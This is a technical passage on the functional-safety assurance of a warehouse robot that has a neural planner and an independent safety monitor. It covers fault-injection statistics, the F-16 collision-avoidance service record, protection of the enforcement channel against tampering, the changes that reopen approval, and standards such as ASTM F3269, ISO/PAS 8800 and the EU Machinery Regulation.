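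To inject faults, Tonetto and colleagues' tool simulates only the block of the calculation that contains the fault and runs the rest of the network as ordinary software. This is on average only 6% slower than the usual shortcut of flipping bits directly in the software's variables. They compared the two methods in a campaign of nearly 42 million temporary faults in ten networks.

On average, 0.55% of the faults in the simulated circuit changed the network's answer, compared with 2.98% of those in the software's variables. Many faults in the circuit have no effect on the answer, for example when the circuit multiplies a corrupted weight by zero. Flipping bits in software therefore overstated the vulnerability about fivefold. The factor ranged from 1.6 for one network, GoogLeNet, to about 11 for another, DeiT-T, so a team can't correct the software results by dividing by five. The two methods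 also ranked the networks differently, with DeiT-T appearing the most vulnerable in the software tests and MobileNetV2 in the circuit simulation.

The circuit simulation also showed which parts to protect first. Each grid element has a control bit, not present in software variables, that makes it take the value from the element above. If a fault sets this bit during a calculation, the error spreads to every element below it in the column, so faults in the upper rows do the most damage.

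Tonetto and colleagues counted a fault as critical if it changed the network's top label. For the warehouse robot's planner, such a change affects only performance. Where a network is part of the safety function, as with cameras that permit higher speeds, the team would have to count the people the network misses instead. The team would also need other tests for the accelerator's memory and data transfers, which are outside the simulated grid.

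### How many injections a claim needs

The formula for failure-free miles also works for injections, with a missed fault in place of a failure. To claim with confidence *C* that the diagnostic coverage is at least *DC*, the team needs

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(DC)}$$

injections without a miss. At 95% confidence:

| Coverage claimed | Grade in ISO 13849 | Injections without a miss |
|---|---|---|
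| 60% | Low | 6 |
| 90% | Medium | 29 |
| 99% | High | 299 |
| 99.9% | High | 2,995 |

If the self-tests miss one injected fault, the team needs 473 injections in total to claim 99% detection with 95% confidence. It has to choose the number of injections before it starts, because adding more until the result looks good reduces the confidence below 95%.

The formula is also valid only if the sample represents the faults that occur in service. In the robot's failure table, the scanner and speed inputs account for an eighth of the dangerous failures, so an eighth of the 299 injections, or about 37, should target those inputs. A representative sample would produce about 21 misses, because the true coverage in that example is only 93%. A team that injected faults only into the processor cores and memory would measure about 99% and would not discover the weak input checks. To claim 99% for each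 of the five parts separately, the team would need 1,495 injections, 299 for each part.

Only dangerous faults count towards the 299. In the motor circuit that Tan and colleagues simulated, 2.7% of the permanent faults disturbed the torque. A team choosing faults at random in a similar circuit would need about 11,000 injections to obtain 299 dangerous ones. That many are easy to simulate but impractical to solder by hand, so teams usually combine a large simulated campaign with a smaller one on the hardware. If the same fault behaves differently in the two, the team needs to correct the simulation before relying on its other results.

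### The F-16's service record

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system has one of the longest public service records of any enforcement system. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop it, says in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It is still in use, and the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician repairing its components in March 2026.

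Before the system entered service, the laboratory carried out 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures, according to the U.S. Air Force. By the 3/*F* rule, this supports a failure probability below about 1 in 560 per pull-up. This is strong evidence for the manoeuvre itself if the test flights resembled real emergencies.

The saves are weaker evidence about reliability. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. To confirm that figure from service alone, the Air Force would need 149 emergencies in a row without a failure. Eleven in a row would support a figure of only about 76%, and the official count leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent.

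The count also omits false interventions, which the developers limited by keeping recoveries within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment. This timing leaves little margin for error in the data. The system relies on satellite navigation and a digital terrain map, according to AFRL, so if the map shows a mountain as too low, the pull-up would be delayed. Test flights over a few ranges can't check the map everywhere the aircraft might fly.

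### Keeping attackers out of the enforcement channel

Failure rates don't apply to attacks, because an attacker can cause two faults at once, choose the worst moment and repeat the attack on every robot of the same type. An attacker who takes over the planner can at worst make the robot stop constantly or do useless work, because the guarantee also covers malicious commands. The danger comes from anyone who can change the monitor or its data.

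The Triton intrusion showed that attackers can reach a safety controller even when it is a separate device. In 2017, attackers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia gained remote access to the computer that engineers used to program the plant's safety controllers. The computer and the controllers were connected by a network, and the attackers loaded their own code into the controllers, whose key switches someone had left in the position that allows programming. The security company FireEye described the intrusion that December.

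The robot's first defence is signed firmware. The monitor's microcontroller checks the firmware for the manufacturer's digital signature at every start and keeps the brakes on if the signature is missing or wrong. It should also reject old versions with known defects, which still have valid signatures. A signature proves only where a program came from, so if an engineer enters the wrong braking deceleration and the manufacturer signs the result, every robot will accept it. An attacker who stole the signing key could reprogram the whole fleet, so the key should be stored offline and require at least two people to use.

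The designer also has to restrict maintenance access. The debug connector that the test team used to flip bits needs a permanent lock before delivery. Changing the distance table should require a technician to turn a key on the parked robot, so that nobody can do it remotely or on many robots at once. The lock has to work in hardware, because faulty or compromised software could turn off a software setting that blocks programming.

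The monitor also needs few data links. While the robot is moving, the only inputs it needs are scanner sweeps, wheel speeds and the planner's fixed-length requests. It can send its log to the warehouse network over a connection that physically carries data in only one direction. These measures don't protect the scanner from someone who covers or dazzles it, so the monitor must brake when the readings stop or become implausible.

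### Which changes reopen the approval

The safety claim holds for every output of the planner, but only for the stated surroundings and faults and for the hardware in the proof. A change therefore reopens the approval if it affects one of these restrictions:

| Change | What it can invalidate | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained planner | Nothing in the proof | A short check that messages still have the agreed format and rate |
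| New scanner | Range, sweep time, measurement error | Reaction budget, input tests, analysis of common causes |
| Higher speed or heavier load | Stopping distance | Distance table, brake tests, step 1 of the test plan |
| New brakes, tyres or floor | Guaranteed deceleration | The same |
| New monitor software | Correctness, timing, diagnostic coverage | Proof or exhaustive check, timing analysis, all four steps |
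| Replacement relay or regulator | Failure rate, independence | Failure calculation, step 4 for a relay or step 2 for a regulator |
| New use of the building | Assumptions about people and obstacles | Hazard analysis |

The distance the robot needs is so close to the scanner's range that small changes matter. Raising its top speed from 2.0 to 2.2 m/s increases that distance to 4.26 metres, which is more than the scanner's range. A load that reduces the deceleration to 1.8 m/s² increases it to 4.11 metres at the old speed. In both cases the monitor would need a new table, and the robot would need a lower speed limit or a longer-range scanner. New monitor software needs the most work, because a revised program on unchanged hardware can be less safe than the old one, as Airbus judged when it told airlines to go back to an earlier version of the A320's flight-control software.

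Freedom to retrain the planner is one of the main practical advantages of this architecture. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) lists it as a benefit and says that upgrading the unverified function after certification should require few changes to the approval. Similarly, the F-16's collision-avoidance system does not need to be approved again when a different pilot flies the aircraft.

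Retraining does matter if the safety claim relies on the planner's low error rate, if the required rate of self-tests depends on how often the monitor intervenes, or if the monitor uses data from the learned system, such as lane boundaries. A larger network can also heat the accelerator more, which matters if the monitor is on the same chip.

To enforce these rules, the manufacturer can store a signed list of the approved parts, software versions and settings in the monitor. At start-up, the monitor compares the list with what is installed and keeps the brakes on if they differ. The planner's weights don't belong on this list. The list also cannot contain facts about the building, so the warehouse operator has to report changes such as a new blind corner or a decision to let staff ride scooters, because these can invalidate the proof even if the robot is unchanged.

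### What the standards require

The new standards for AI differ mainly in whether they regulate the enforcement channel or the network. F3269, which the American standards organisation ASTM wrote with drones in mind, regulates the enforcement channel. ASTM still listed the 2021 edition as active in March 2026. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including engineers from Boeing and the American aviation authority, have explained the reasoning behind the standard's revision.

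Its mandatory requirements match much of the work on the robot. The designer must quantify every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery, detect and handle failures of the enforcement parts, and ensure that the actuators always receive commands from exactly one source. Only the monitor may set the switch, and the backup controller's output must be ready when the monitor selects it.

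The designer must also calculate the coverage, which ASTM defines as

$$D_{RTA} = D_{RF} \cap D_{M}$$

Here *D_RF* is the set of conditions in which a backup controller can keep the system safe, and *D_M* is the set in which a monitor can detect danger. The system may operate only in conditions that belong to both sets. At a corner where the robot's scanner can detect objects only up to 2 metres ahead, the brakes work normally, but at 2.0 m/s the monitor would detect a person too late. That speed is therefore outside *D_M*, and the robot may not travel that fast until it has passed the corner.

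F3269 contains no failure rates of its own. A separate safety assessment determines how rigorously the designer must develop the enforcement parts. The standard recommends but does not require an acceptable false-alarm rate, protection against rapid switching and partitioning of the system, and it does not cover the integration of hardware and software. The designer therefore needs other standards to justify the separation between planner and monitor. The introduction to F3269 notes that authorities had no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions when the committee wrote the standard.

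For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800 in 2024, which applies mainly to the network. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, its subjects include safety requirements, data quality, verification, architectural measures against failures, and the evidence for the final safety argument. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that developers first decide which parts they can still develop under ISO 26262, then apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the AI system and its models. In a car with a neural planner and a conventional monitor, the planner would come under ISO/PAS 8800 and the monitor under ISO 26262.

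According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers derive the network's safety requirements from sources that include a definition of the possible inputs, safety analyses, and weaknesses that appear in operation. The monitor's log of rejected commands would be a good place to find such weaknesses. Evidence about data and training applies to a particular trained network, so after retraining, developers may have to reassess the part of the safety case that depends on that evidence, even if the proof of the enforcement channel still holds.

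ISO/IEC TS 22440, for functional safety in general, is closer to the warehouse robot but unfinished. Its predecessor, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report that offers guidance. The new specification will contain requirements, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's project page, gives three uses of AI that it will cover:

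- AI inside a safety function, such as cameras with a neural detector that permit higher speeds.
- A conventional safety function that protects people from a system with AI, such as the robot's monitor.
- AI as a tool for developing or verifying a safety function, such as the language model in SafeGen.

The British standards body BSI says the specification will also include general considerations on how security threats affect safety. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. In June, NVIDIA called TS 22440 "an emerging standard" and said that the company holds the convenorship, so a seller of safety computers for robots is helping to lead work on the rules for them. Until the specification is complete, the robot's designer can apply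 IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 to the enforcement channel, which contains no AI.

EASA's guidance on machine learning in aviation also concentrates on the network. The second issue of its concept paper (March 2024) covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not more autonomous ones. Applicants have to define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and verify the trained model. The concept paper is guidance, not binding law. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

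The EU Machinery Regulation is binding and is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning if they ensure a safety function. The monitor, not the planner, ensures the robot's safety function, so the planner alone should not trigger this requirement. A neural detector that permits higher speeds could trigger it, although the wording leaves some doubt about whether a network with fixed weights counts as "self-evolving".

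The regulation also requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. Manufacturers must keep the installed versions of the safety software traceable for five years after each upload. If an operator makes a change that the manufacturer did not plan, and it creates a hazard that requires new protective devices and a modified safety control system, the operator takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. A warehouse company that raised the robot's speed limit and had to add a second scanner would probably take on these duties. Retraining that the manufacturer had planned for would not transfer them.
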